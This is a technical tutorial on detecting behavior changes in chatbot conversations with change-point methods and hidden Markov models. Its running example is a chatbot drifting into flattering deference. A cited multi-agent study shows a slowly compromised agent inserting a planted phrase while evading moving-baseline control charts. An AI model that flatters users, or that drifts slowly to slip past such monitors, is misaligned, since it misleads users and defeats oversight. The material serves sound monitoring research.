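Adjusting for the user is riskier than adjusting for surgical patients, because a patient's risk before surgery can't result from the operation, whereas a user's messages result partly from the chatbot's replies. Suppose a chatbot starts flattering the user at turn 7, its deference score rises 3 points, and the user becomes more excited. If excited users in other conversations get replies that score 2 points higher for deference, the regression would attribute 2 of the 3 points to the user, even though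 the chatbot changed first. That attribution could be right if the user's excitement came first. The safest practice is to run the analysis with and without the user's features. If the change appears only without them, the model and the user changed together, and the transcript alone probably can't establish which of them led.

A model's behavior can depend heavily on its conversation partner. When Ko and Geiping paired different models, each tended to finish closer to the other's usual end region than it did when debating itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted its partners strongly but shifted little itself, while GPT-4.1 nano shifted easily. The size of the effect may differ with human users, who don't write like Claude Haiku. But a baseline built from conversations with one kind of user, including simulated users, could be wrong for another kind.

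### Dependence on earlier replies

Even after accounting for the topic and the user, neighboring scores may be similar because the model reads its own earlier replies. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured this persistence for three behaviors: factual errors (hallucination), refusal and sycophancy. They used three open models, generated 100 conversations of 20 turns for each combination of model and dataset, and marked whether each reply showed the behavior. They then treated the marks as a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of each state depends only on the state before it.

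The summary statistic is the trace of the transition matrix, which is the probability that a reply shows the behavior if the previous reply did, plus the probability that it doesn't if the previous reply didn't. If the previous reply makes no difference, the trace is 1. The mean across the six datasets was 1.31, and the two refusal datasets had traces of 1.57 and 1.59. In the first of these, the models refused 90 percent of the time after a refusal and 33 percent of the time after any other reply.

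The trace has a simple connection to autocorrelation. Let Xₜ be 1 if reply t shows the behavior and 0 if not, and write a for P(1 | 1), the probability that the behavior follows itself, and b for P(0 | 0). The expected value of the next mark is 1 − b after a 0 and a after a 1, which a single line can express:

E[Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ] = (1 − b) + (a + b − 1)Xₜ.

The slope, a + b − 1, is the trace minus 1. When the series is stable, successive marks have the same variance, so the slope equals the correlation between them. The lag-one autocorrelation ρ of the refusal marks is therefore 0.57 to 0.59. The correlation between marks k turns apart is ρᵏ.

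Positive autocorrelation makes a series less informative than its length suggests. For estimating an average, n turns are worth approximately

n(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent ones. With ρ between 0.57 and 0.59, 20 turns of refusal scores carry about as much information as 5 or 6 independent turns. With the overall mean trace of 1.31, they are worth 10 or 11. A test that assumes 20 independent turns will treat ordinary runs of refusals as evidence of a new regime.

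But the way Simhi and colleagues built the conversations could have created much of this persistence. They started from a random question and repeatedly added the most similar unused one. A request for help with a weapon would tend to follow another such request, and a model that ignored the earlier turns might refuse both. Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of requests in half of the conversations and 10 percent in the other half, and its decisions within each conversation are independent. Pooling all the transitions gives a trace of 1.64, which is higher than the trace for either refusal dataset, even though no reply affected the next one.

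They also ran the experiment with the questions in random order. For Llama-3.1 only, they compared replies to the same questions after a reply that showed the behavior and after one that didn't. The table gives the trace minus 1 in all three conditions.

| Behavior and dataset | Similar questions in sequence | Shuffled questions | Same question, different previous reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, NaturalQA | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
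| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Refusal, Sorry-Bench | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Sycophancy, user is right | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Sycophancy, user is wrong | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

Shuffling removed most of the persistence. Simhi and colleagues conclude that a model's history influences it mainly when the conversation stays on one subject, but the shuffled condition is equally compatible with similar questions simply getting similar answers.

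The last column helps separate the two because it keeps the question fixed. A previous refusal raised the probability of another by only 5 to 17 percentage points, compared with 57 to 59 in the similar-question conversations. Ordering by similarity therefore seems to account for most of the persistence in refusals. Sycophancy was less persistent than refusal in those conversations, but much of its persistence remained when the question was fixed. These figures come from a single model and only from questions that had followed both kinds of reply. The earlier questions differed along with the earlier replies, so the last column may still overstate the influence of the model's own words.

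Real users often ask several related questions in a row, so their conversations probably resemble the first condition more than the shuffled one. If the persistence comes from the questions, a regression on topic will remove it, but if it comes from the replies, the analyst needs a time-series model.

The simplest such model predicts each score from the one before. Fan, Fearnhead and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection*, use the residuals

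yₜ = xₜ − ρxₜ₋₁,

where x is the score after subtracting its normal mean. If the model is right, these residuals are independent as long as nothing changes, and methods designed for independent data become usable.

However, using residuals also removes part of a lasting change. With ρ = 0.5, a 3-point step raises the residual by 3 points at the change point but by only 1.5 points at every later turn, because the previous score has then risen too. In general, the later shift is 1 − ρ times the original one. Fan and colleagues build this pattern into their test, which checks for one large jump followed by a smaller, steady shift. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) warns that an analyst who applies an ordinary step detector to the residuals can misjudge the size of the change and where it began.

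The analyst also has to estimate ρ, and a change in the series distorts the estimate. Over all twelve turns of the example series, the lag-one autocorrelation is 0.34. Within each half it is −0.5, though six scores are far too few for a reliable estimate. The positive value comes entirely from the step. Using it would treat part of the change as autocorrelation and shrink the step to 2 points from turn 8 onward. Ignoring autocorrelation can also lead to too many or too few change points (*Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints*, 2021). Fan and colleagues estimate ρ from a stretch of data with no change, which could be past conversations of the same type.

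Even a good estimate can't always settle whether a series has changed. In temperature records, for example, long memory (dependence that fades slowly) and sudden shifts can produce the same kinds of runs. *Changepoint Detection* (2021), an analysis of temperatures in central England, favored shifts over long memory. That comparison was possible only because the record is the longest publicly available one of its kind, and a twelve-turn transcript is too short to support it.

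### The conversation's own early turns

Using the early turns as a reference period avoids having to find comparable conversations. It also adjusts for anything constant, such as a user who is always polite. But a few turns give a poor estimate of the baseline, and the error affects every later comparison.

Gandy and Kvaløy show how sensitive a CUSUM is to this error. In their example, a CUSUM that uses the true mean runs for 100 observations on average before a false alarm. When the mean is estimated from six independent turns, the typical error is 0.41 standard deviations. By a standard approximation, an estimate that is too low by that amount cuts the average to about 21 turns, and one that is too high by that amount raises it to about 870. The high estimate would also make the monitor slow to detect a real change. Even with 1,000 past observations, a typical error moves the average to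 about 86 or 116.

Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2025), in *Joint Detection of Fraud and Concept Drift in Online Conversations*, tested a reference period of this kind on very short simulated networking dialogues (median 11 messages) in which one party may start asking for personal information. They treated the first such request as the change. Their detector learned what normal messages look like and flagged the ones that didn't fit. They compared it with a trivial rule that always reports a change at message 4.

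When the detector learned only from the recent messages of the same dialogue, it did no better than the trivial rule. The scores were 0.443 and 0.441, on a scale where a detector that never raises an alarm gets 0.5. Both located 87 percent of the changes, but this is weak evidence of skill because 87 percent of the requests came at message 2 or 4. Both also raised false alarms in 99 percent of the dialogues without a request.

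Learning from normal messages pooled across other dialogues raised the score to 0.715. This version located fewer of the changes (78 percent) but reduced false alarms to 35 percent, still far too many for routine use. It also did best when the request came late. In the 38 dialogues where the request came at message 6 or later, it located 32 percent of the changes, compared with 8 percent for the version that used the dialogue's own history and none for the trivial rule. The pooled version needs enough data, though. When Şenol and colleagues tuned it on 40 dialogues, only seven of them without a request, it scored 0.486.

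Tests of change detectors on conversations should include a trivial rule for comparison. If the experimenter always introduces the change at turn 7, a program that always outputs "turn 7" will get a perfect score.

In long conversations, the analyst can keep updating the baseline, for example by using the average of the previous w turns. The baseline then adjusts to gradual, harmless changes, but it also soon absorbs a lasting change. With w = 3, the score at turn 7 of the example is 3.33 points above the baseline. By turn 10, the baseline includes only scores from after the change, and the difference is zero. Slow drift is even harder to detect this way. If deference rises by a third of a point per turn, each score is only two thirds of a point above the baseline, however far deference has risen overall.

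Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five AI agents that exchanged answers, some of which went out of date. They summarized the group's state as one number per step. Limits on this number estimated once, from steps 100 to 300, gave repeated false alarms as the agents learned new facts. Limits based on the latest 200 steps adapted to the learning and mostly avoided false alarms. These limits also detected the change when one agent switched within 10 steps to giving a planted phrase in most of its answers. When the agent made the same switch over 800 steps, the number stayed largely within the limits, although the other agents' accuracy suffered more lasting damage than after the fast switch.

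Helm and colleagues prove, for independent scores, that once the window lies entirely after a lasting shift, the chance of an alarm returns to the ordinary false-alarm rate. A CUSUM with the same moving baseline has the same limitation, since it stops accumulating evidence of the shift at that point. Helm and colleagues also conjecture that no monitor can both ignore all legitimate learning and catch every slow adversary. Even without a proof, an analyst who monitors conversations with a moving baseline should also keep a fixed one, and investigate when the two disagree.

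### Asking the same question again

An analyst with access to the model can run an experiment instead of using a statistical baseline. For example, they can send the user's message from turn 12 to the same model without the first 11 turns, then score the new reply and the original. Topic and difficulty are the same because both replies answer the same message. The test takes at least one extra model call per turn and works only for messages that make sense on their own.

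However, a fresh reply may not be normal. When DeepSeek-7B was asked BoolQ questions (the yes-or-no questions in Neergaard and colleagues' experiment) with no earlier turns, it got only 14 percent right and answered "I don't know" to 42 percent. It became more accurate after most kinds of earlier conversation, so a comparison with its fresh replies would show an improvement merely because a conversation had come first. A model should also use what the user has told it. If the user mentioned a nut allergy at turn 3, a recipe at turn 12 should differ from one in a new chat.

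The answer can also depend on ordinary differences in history. In Simhi and colleagues' similar-question conversations with Llama-3.1, 9 to 33 percent of the questions that appeared in more than one conversation, depending on the dataset, got a reply showing the behavior in one conversation and a reply without it in another. Llama always chose its most probable next word, so random sampling can't explain the difference. A single disagreement between the fresh and the original reply is therefore weak evidence of a change. It is better to put the same question at the end of many ordinary conversations of similar length and topic, and count how often the reply differs from the fresh one as much as the suspect reply does.

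Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) used a related design in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*. They kept the user's requests the same, but had one model write every reply except the last and a second model write the last one. They then compared the second model's score with its score when it had written every reply itself. The nine models gave 72 such pairings, which they tested on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks.

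On Multi-IF, where the instructions accumulate over three turns, changing which model wrote the earlier replies shifted the success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points. The largest gain was for GPT-5-nano when it took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5, possibly because Claude's replies were good examples of following the instructions. On questions about a text passage, the effects reached about 4 points. Between 22 and 25 percent of the pairings differed significantly from the control at the 95 percent level, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance. The models could see the passage throughout, so missing information can't explain the effects on that benchmark.

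These experiments clearly show that earlier replies influence later ones. They are also relevant to services that switch models mid-conversation, whether for an upgrade or because the first model is unavailable. The new model's usual scores may be the wrong baseline after a switch, because it normally continues from its own replies rather than another model's. Khraishi and colleagues therefore recommend directly monitoring the first turns after a switch.

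In the same study, two numbers per model predicted 70 to 74 percent of the variation in these effects. One describes how much a model's replies help or harm whichever model takes over, and the other describes how much the model gains or loses by continuing from another's replies. An operator could use these numbers to adjust the baseline for an untested pairing. But the second number transferred poorly between the two benchmarks (a correlation of about 0.2), so the operator would have to estimate it separately for each kind of task.

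## Locating changes in a finished transcript

To locate changes in a finished transcript, the analyst starts with the score series, or with the residuals after adjusting for topic or turn number, and produces a list of change points, which may be empty.

### One possible change

The simplest search allows at most one change and tries every possible position for it. For each split, the analyst calculates the mean score on each side and adds up the squared differences between each score and the mean for its side. The split with the smallest total is the best estimate of where the change happened.

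For the example series (2, 3, 2, 1, 3, 1, 5, 4, 6, 5, 4, 6), a single mean of 3.5 for all twelve turns leaves a squared error of 35. Each possible split leaves less:

| Split after turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 32.5 | 32.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 | 20.5 | 8.0 | 15.7 | 16.6 | 26.0 | 29.6 | 28.2 |

The best split comes after turn 6, which makes turn 7 the estimated change point. It reduces the error by 27. In general, the reduction is

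G = (n₁n₂ / n) × (difference between the two means)²,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of turns on the two sides and n is their total. A large G thus needs a big difference in means and enough turns on both sides. For normally distributed scores with variance σ², G/σ² is the likelihood-ratio statistic for a change at that split, as Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2022), in *Detecting A Single Change-point*, explain. If the location is unknown, the natural test statistic is the largest value over all splits.

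For yes-or-no scores, a binomial likelihood replaces the squared error. If K of the N turns in a segment show the behavior, and p̂ = K/N, the segment's cost is

−[K log p̂ + (N − K) log(1 − p̂)].

The search is otherwise the same.

### Could chance produce the same split?

A search for the best split will always find one, even in pure noise. A permutation test measures how good the best split tends to be when nothing has changed. *Single Change-Point Detection via Energy Distance with Application to Genomic Data* (2026) gives the usual procedure, which is to shuffle the series many times, find the best split in each shuffled version, and count how often it is at least as good as the best split in the original. The test is valid if the scores are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering is equally likely when there is no change.

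The example is small enough to calculate the p-value exactly. The six high scores (4 to 6) can be placed among the twelve turns in 924 ways. Only two of these allow a reduction of 27, those with all the high scores at the end or all at the start. The p-value is therefore 2/924, or about 0.002. For longer series the analyst has to use random shuffles. *High-dimensional Change-point Detection Using Generalized Homogeneity Metrics* (2021) points out that B shuffles can't give a p-value below 1/(B + 1), so the minimum with 199 shuffles is 0.005.

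Coarser scores weaken the evidence. If the judge had marked only whether deference reached 5, the series would have four positive turns, all in the second half. The best split would still come after turn 6, but 42 of the 495 possible placements of four positives have a best split that fits at least as well, so p would rise to 0.085.

A common mistake is to find the best split and then test it with an ordinary significance test, as if it had been chosen in advance. In a 12-turn series of independent, normally distributed scores with no change, at least one of the 11 splits will look significant at the 5 percent level roughly a quarter of the time. *Post-selection inference for quantifying uncertainty in changes in variance* (Carrington and Fearnhead, 2024) describes the problem as using the data twice, first to detect the change and then to test it.

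The best split in any series, including pure noise, will beat most random splits. *When Should LLMs Reason?* (2026) relies on this comparison to look for shifts in a model's uncertainty from token to token within a reply. It finds that the best splits explain 2.3 to 4 times as much variance as randomly placed ones (p < 0.001), but this does not by itself show that the shifts are real. The shuffling test avoids this problem because it searches for the best split again after each shuffle.

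Another remedy is *post-selection inference*, which compares the observed difference only with differences from hypothetical data that would have led to the same split. *Computing Valid p-value for Optimal Changepoint by Selective Inference using Dynamic Programming* (2020) shows that these p-values are uniformly distributed when there is no change, as they should be, while the naive ones are not. *Testing for a Change in Mean After Changepoint Detection* (2019) tests whether the mean changed near the estimated turn instead of exactly at it. This suits conversations better, since an analyst rarely cares whether flattery began at turn 40 or turn 41.

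### When neighboring scores are alike

The permutation test gives p-values that are too small when scores are autocorrelated, because autocorrelated scores are not exchangeable. Shuffling separates similar neighbors, so the shuffled series contain fewer long runs of similar scores than a real conversation in which the model's behavior didn't change. If the correlation between neighboring turns is 0.5, the difference between the means of two adjacent six-turn halves has about twice the variance it would have if the scores were independent.

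One solution is to shuffle blocks of consecutive turns, which preserves the dependence within each block. *Detecting Multiple Change Points Using Adaptive Regression Splines* (2018), a study of neural recordings, sets the block length by how far the autocorrelation extends. This works for long series, but short ones have too few blocks. With blocks of two turns, the 12-turn example has six blocks, and the smallest possible p-value for its perfectly separated halves is 2/20, or 0.1. With blocks of three, it is one third. A conversation needs at least 24 turns before blocks of three can give a p-value below 0.05 for halves that separate perfectly.

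A *parametric bootstrap* is usually more practical for chats. The analyst fits a model with autocorrelation but no change, simulates a thousand or more series of the same length from it, and finds the best split in each. The p-value is the share of simulated series whose best split is at least as good as the best split in the real series. The result depends on the assumed autocorrelation, which should come from other conversations of the same type.

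### Several changes

A long conversation may change more than once. Adding change points always improves the fit, and twelve segments of one turn each would reduce the error in the example to zero. The usual solution is to charge a penalty β for each change point and minimize

total cost of the segments + β × (number of change points).

A series of n turns has 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible segmentations, or 2,048 for twelve turns, so longer series need an efficient search. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011) compare the main search methods in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*.

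*Binary segmentation* repeats the single-change search. It finds the best split of the whole series and accepts it if the cost falls by more than β. It then searches each part separately, and continues until no part has an acceptable split. This is fast, but an early decision can rule out the best answer. Suppose every score is 2 except for two 5s at turns 6 and 7, and β is 5. Marking a change at both ends of the pair of 5s reduces the error by 15, which exceeds the total penalty of 10. But no single split reduces the error by more than about 2.1, so binary segmentation stops and reports no change.

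*Optimal partitioning* avoids this by working forward through the series. Let F(t) be the lowest penalized cost for the first t turns, and C(s+1, t) the cost of treating turns s+1 to t as one segment. Starting from F(0) = −β, the method calculates

F(t) = min over s < t of [F(s) + C(s+1, t) + β].

At every turn, the algorithm tries each possible position for the latest change and reuses the best solution for the turns before it. In the example with β = 5, the best solution for the first six turns has no change, which gives F(6) = 4. Treating turns 7 to 12 as a second segment gives F(12) = 4 + 4 + 5 = 13, compared with 35 for no change. Tracing back the choices that led to F(12) gives the change points.

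*PELT* (Pruned Exact Linear Time) finds the same answer but skips candidates that can no longer be optimal. With squared error, it permanently drops a candidate s as soon as F(s) + C(s+1, t) ≥ F(t). At turn 9 of the example, the candidate with no change so far gives −5 + 24 = 19, while F(9) is 11, so PELT stops checking whether the current regime began at turn 1.

Exact and approximate searches can give very different results. On hourly wave heights in the North Atlantic from 2005 to 2012, Killick and colleagues found 17 changes in variability with PELT and only 6 with binary segmentation, which missed every transition between 2008 and 2012. In their simulations with a fixed, small number of changes, though, the two methods were about equally accurate. PELT's speed matters less for chats, because even for a conversation of 5,000 turns, optimal partitioning considers only about 12.5 million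 segments, which an ordinary computer can handle. The extra speed becomes useful for series of tokens or for thousands of simulations.

None of these methods can recognize a regime that recurs, which is a job for hidden Markov models.

### Choosing the penalty

The penalty largely determines how many changes the analyst reports. Two standard choices are the Akaike information criterion (AIC), with β = 2p, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), with β = p log n, where p is the number of parameters each change adds. Counting both the new mean and the location of the change gives p = 2. For the example's twelve turns with σ = 1, the AIC penalty is 4 points of squared error and the BIC penalty is about 5. Both give a single change after turn 6, as does every penalty between 1.2 and 27.

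Detecting weaker changes depends more on the choice of penalty, and the standard penalties are rather lenient for short series. By a rough calculation, a penalty of 5 would still produce at least one false change in about 15 percent of 12-turn series with no real change, so setting the penalty by simulation is safer.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) give the most thorough recent application to language models in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, although they study steps of written reasoning instead of turns of dialogue. They had Qwen3 models solve math problems, then restarted the solution 50 times from each step and recorded how often it reached the original answer. They applied PELT with a binomial cost to the resulting series. To set the penalty for each combination of model and dataset, they simulated 1,000 flat series of realistic lengths and chose the smallest penalty at which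 PELT found a change in at most 2 percent of them. The penalty was 5 log-likelihood units (equivalent to 10 points of squared error in the example) where the median solution had 11 to 15 steps, and 8 where it had around 300, because longer series offer more opportunities for a false change.

The simulated series should also have the autocorrelation of real conversations. *Nonparametric Multi Change Point Detection for Markov Chains via Adaptive Clustering* (2026) applied a version of PELT to a simulated series in which each value depended on the previous one. This version reported eight changes when the series had three. A higher penalty would probably have removed some of the false changes, but a penalty calibrated on independent data would be too low.

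A *minimum segment length* separately protects against outliers. If every segment must contain at least two turns, one odd reply can't form its own regime. In Du and colleagues' simulations, this rule prevented single-step spikes from counting as changes. It also makes a real change at the last turn undetectable, which seems a reasonable tradeoff.

Some analysts run several methods and keep the changes that most of them find. *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* (Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues, 2026) combines ten algorithms and suggests keeping a change if at least five find it. This protects against the quirks of any one algorithm, but not against noise or judge errors in the scores, which affect all ten.

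### Changes in more than the average

A mean can stay the same while the behavior changes. For example, replies could go from consistently moderate deference to alternating between flattery and bluntness. *Kernel change-point methods* can detect such changes, and they also work on embeddings. They use a function k(x, y) that measures the similarity of two observations. The cost of a segment from turn s to turn e is

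C(s, e) = Σ k(Yₜ, Yₜ) − [1/(e − s + 1)] Σ Σ k(Yᵢ, Yⱼ),

where the sums cover all turns, or all pairs of turns, in the segment. The cost is low if the turns resemble one another. With k(x, y) = xy it is exactly the squared error, while some other kernels respond to any difference in distribution. PELT can minimize the penalized total as before.

Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Unsupervised Text Segmentation via Kernel Change-Point Detection on Sentence Embeddings*, prove that this approach can locate changes even if nearby units of text depend on one another. However, the penalty in their proof is far too large for chats. Even if only adjacent turns are dependent and the kernel never exceeds 1, it exceeds the greatest possible cost of any conversation shorter than about 75,000 turns, so the method would never report a change in one. They call the theory a conservative guarantee rather than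 a tuning rule, and in practice they chose a much smaller penalty by looking for the bend (or elbow) in a curve. With that smaller penalty, the method usually beat older unsupervised ones at finding section boundaries in Wikipedia articles and other documents.

Those boundaries were changes of topic, so an analyst looking for changes in behavior would first need to remove the topic from the embeddings. The results also depend on the kernel. When Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez segmented 391 of Taylor Swift's tweets, only one of the two kernels identified a separate period around her albums *folklore* and *evermore*.

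Another option is to ask a language model to point out the changes, but this can introduce its own bias. In *Beyond Continuity*, most models were worse at detecting changes of topic that came later in the conversation.

### Drift that looks like a step

Step methods can approximate a slope only with steps. Suppose deference rises by a third of a point per turn for twelve turns. The total squared error is 15.9, and a split in the middle reduces it by 12. That reduction is larger than either standard penalty, so the method reports a change at turn 7, even though deference rose at the same rate throughout.

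The permutation test can't distinguish a step from a slope. A steadily rising series also has its six lowest scores first and its six highest last, so its p-value is 2/924, the same as for the example. In both cases, the test correctly rejects the hypothesis that the order is random.

Du and colleagues measured this error on simulated series. When a change took five steps, their procedure still attributed it to a single step in 81 percent of series. When it took ten steps, the procedure did so in 67 percent. They estimate that only 2 to 13 percent of their real series contained such gradual changes. This low share may not hold for conversations, where gradual drift is one of the main things analysts look for.

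One check is to fit a straight line as well. On the example series, the line leaves a squared error of 15.4, compared with 8 for the step, so the step fits clearly better, even though it uses one more parameter. Another check is to test for a trend within each segment. Du and colleagues found trends in 11 to 15 percent of their segments, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance. With only six turns per segment, this test would miss most slopes, so it is better to model the slope directly with a growth curve.

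Finding no steps isn't evidence of drift either. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) tracked the monthly mix of topics in Reddit discussions about AI in education. PELT found no break at any tested penalty, from 5 upward, and the study concluded that the mix had changed gradually. But the series consisted of proportions, which produce tiny squared errors. Suppose 10 percentage points shifted permanently from one topic to another halfway through three years. If the proportions were not rescaled first, adding a break there would reduce the error by only 0.18, far less than the lowest penalty, so PELT might have missed even a sudden change of that size. Two other methods returned as many breaks as they were set to find, as they would for any series. The study used the two-break version to divide the discussion into phases, which is fine as a summary but doesn't show that the phases are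 real.

### How precisely a change can be placed

The best split is an estimate, and nearby splits may fit almost as well. Du and colleagues slide each change point across the two neighboring segments and keep every position whose log-likelihood is within 2 units of the best. For normal scores with σ = 1, these are the positions whose squared error is within 4 points of the minimum. In the example, the second-best split has a squared error 7.7 points above the minimum, so only the split after turn 6 remains.

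If the change were half as large, with every score in the second half 1.5 points lower, the same rule would keep the splits after turns 4, 6, 7, 8 and 11. The change would still be large enough to outweigh the BIC penalty, but the analyst couldn't responsibly name the message that caused it. A report should give the whole set of plausible turns. Du and colleagues needed to attribute each change to one step, so they discarded about a quarter of the otherwise acceptable changes, those whose set contained more than one step.

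They also split the 50 restarts at each step in half, located the changes with one half and checked them with the other. Between 97 and 99 percent of these changes held up, compared with 10 to 36 percent of those found by testing each step separately. This is strong evidence that pooling whole segments works better than comparing neighboring points. It doesn't show that the changes were sudden, since a gradual change would also appear in both halves. An analyst with two judges could run a similar check, but agreement would rule out only the judges' random errors.

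### Applications to conversations and agents

Few published studies seem to apply these methods to turn-by-turn scores of chatbot conversations. The nearest examples involve people or other kinds of AI output. *Toxicity Begets Toxicity* (2025) used standard change-point algorithms to find where conversations in political podcasts became more or less toxic. *Computational Measurement of Team-Process Phase Dynamics in Collaborative Virtual Reality* (2026) grouped transcript segments into longer chunks before looking for phases in teamwork, because single segments were often too short and ambiguous. *Segmenting Human-LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection* (2026) locates the boundaries between human and machine writing, and gives more weight to sentences whose scores are more informative. The same weighting would suit chats, where a one-line reply gives much less evidence of the chatbot's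 behavior than a long one.

Changes are hard to locate in short series. *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay, 2026) studied AI agents that save notes on their own experience, and used PELT to test whether the notes changed before the agents' accuracy fell. Across 82 suitable series, PELT found both a change in the notes and a fall in accuracy in at most 18 for any measure of the notes. For the main measure, the average similarity between notes, it found both in 7.

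They then used the first checkpoint after peak accuracy as the reference point, instead of the detected fall in accuracy, which gave as many as 51 usable series for one measure. However, almost every noisy series has a peak followed by a lower value, so this reference point doesn't require a real decline. The notes did seem to change before this point, but so did the simple count of notes.

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, calculates how large a change has to be. Suppose accuracy is p₀ before the change and p₁ after it, and the analyst averages W turns from each of m conversations. The smallest detectable drop is about

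δ = [z₁₋α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))] / √(mW),

where z₁₋α and z_β are normal quantiles for the false-alarm rate α and the detection probability β (here not a penalty). With accuracy of 80 percent before the change, 20 turns after it, a 5 percent false-alarm rate and an 80 percent chance of detection, the drop has to be at least 24 percentage points. This is optimistic for a finished transcript, because it assumes that the analyst already knows p₀ and where to look.

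Pooling six conversations reduces the detectable drop to 10 points, and pooling 18 reduces it to 5, but only if the conversations change at about the same turn. In Şenol's own experiment, three models tracked quantities such as stock levels through 100-turn dialogues. Their average accuracy fell from about 60 percent in the first five turns to about 10 percent after turn 20. That smooth average could hide sudden failures in individual dialogues, since a model that gets one total wrong may carry the error into later turns. Searching each dialogue separately for its best split, and comparing how well a step and a slope fit the data, would help to determine whether accuracy fell suddenly or gradually.

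## Modeling recurring regimes with hidden Markov models

Unlike change-point methods, a *hidden Markov model* (HMM) can identify a recurring regime, because it assumes that a conversation moves among a small number of regimes and can return to earlier ones. If a chatbot is deferential from turn 7 to turn 12 and again from turn 30, both stretches belong to the same regime and share one mean. The analyst can then estimate how often the chatbot enters that regime and how long it stays there.

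Fox, Sudderth and colleagues (2009) chose an HMM for this reason in *A sticky HDP-HMM with application to speaker diarization*. They wanted to work out who was speaking at each moment of a recorded meeting, where people speak, stop and speak again.

### The three parts of the model

Let zₜ be the regime at turn t. The analyst sees only the scores, so zₜ is a *hidden state*. The model has three parts:

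- The *initial distribution* gives the probability of starting in each regime, πₖ = P(z₁ = k).
- The *transition matrix* gives the probability of moving from one regime to another between turns, Aᵢⱼ = P(zₜ₊₁ = j | zₜ = i). The diagonal entries are the probabilities of staying.
- The *score distributions* fₖ(x) describe how likely each score is in each regime.

In a hidden Markov model, the next regime depends only on the current regime, and each score depends only on the regime that produced it. All autocorrelation in the scores must therefore come from the regimes, which is a strong assumption for conversations.

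For the example series, suppose there are two regimes with normally distributed scores, a low one with mean 2 and a high one with mean 5. Both have a standard deviation of 1. The two regimes are equally likely at the start, and the probability of staying in the same regime at each step is 0.9.

With a staying probability of 0.9, regimes last 10 turns on average, but the most common length is a single turn, because a regime lasts exactly k turns with probability 0.1 × 0.9ᵏ⁻¹. *Hidden semi-Markov models* avoid this by giving regime length its own distribution, but they require more computation. Fox and colleagues kept the simpler model because it fitted the lengths of their speakers' turns reasonably well.

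### From scores to regimes

The *forward filter* calculates the probability of each regime from the scores so far. It predicts the current regime from the previous turn, then updates the prediction with the new score:

aₜ(j) ∝ fⱼ(xₜ) Σᵢ aₜ₋₁(i) Aᵢⱼ,

where aₜ(j) is the probability of regime j after turn t, and the values are rescaled to add up to 1.

After turn 6 of the example, the probability of the high regime is almost zero, so its predicted probability for turn 7 is 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9. A score of x is exp(3x − 10.5) times as likely in the high regime as in the low one. The score of 5 at turn 7 is therefore about 90 times as likely in the high regime, which raises the odds to 10 to 1 and the probability to 0.91. The predicted probability for turn 8 is 0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 0.09, or 0.83. The score of 4 at turn 8 is 4.5 times as likely in the high regime, which raises the probability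 to 0.96.

*Smoothing* also uses the later scores. It works backward from the last turn, where the smoothed and filtered probabilities are equal:

sₜ(i) = aₜ(i) Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ sₜ₊₁(j) / qₜ₊₁(j),

where qₜ₊₁(j) is the filter's prediction for turn t + 1 before it uses that turn's score.

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
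| High regime, filtered | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| High regime, smoothed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The filter suits live conversations, and smoothing finished transcripts. If turn 8 had scored 2, the filtered probability would have dropped from 0.91 to 0.05 in one turn. The near-certainty in the table comes partly from treating the means, spread and staying probability as known. If the analyst has to estimate them from the same twelve scores, the true uncertainty is greater.

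*Viterbi decoding* finds the single most probable sequence of regimes. Twelve turns and two regimes allow 4,096 sequences, but the algorithm only needs to keep the best one ending in each regime at each turn:

Vₜ(j) = log fⱼ(xₜ) + maxᵢ [Vₜ₋₁(i) + log Aᵢⱼ].

Viterbi decoding resembles optimal partitioning, except that the transition probabilities set the penalty for switching. At a staying probability of 0.9, a switch lowers the log-likelihood by log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, relative to staying. That equals 4.4 points of squared error, which is between the AIC and BIC penalties for the same series. In the example, Viterbi decoding gives six low turns followed by six high ones.

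### A single odd score

If the score at turn 4 is 5 instead of 1, assigning that turn to the high regime raises the log-likelihood of its score by (5 − 2)²/2, or 4.5. It also requires two switches, one into the high regime and one back. At a staying probability of 0.9, the switches reduce the path's log-probability by 4.4, so Viterbi decoding gives a high regime lasting one turn. At 0.95, they reduce it by 5.9, so the decoded path stays in the low regime, with the 5 as an unusual score.

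The result changes at a staying probability of about 0.905, and twelve turns are too few to estimate it that precisely. The smoothed probabilities show this uncertainty better. They give turn 4 a 0.58 chance of belonging to the high regime in the first case and 0.24 in the second, so neither answer is secure.

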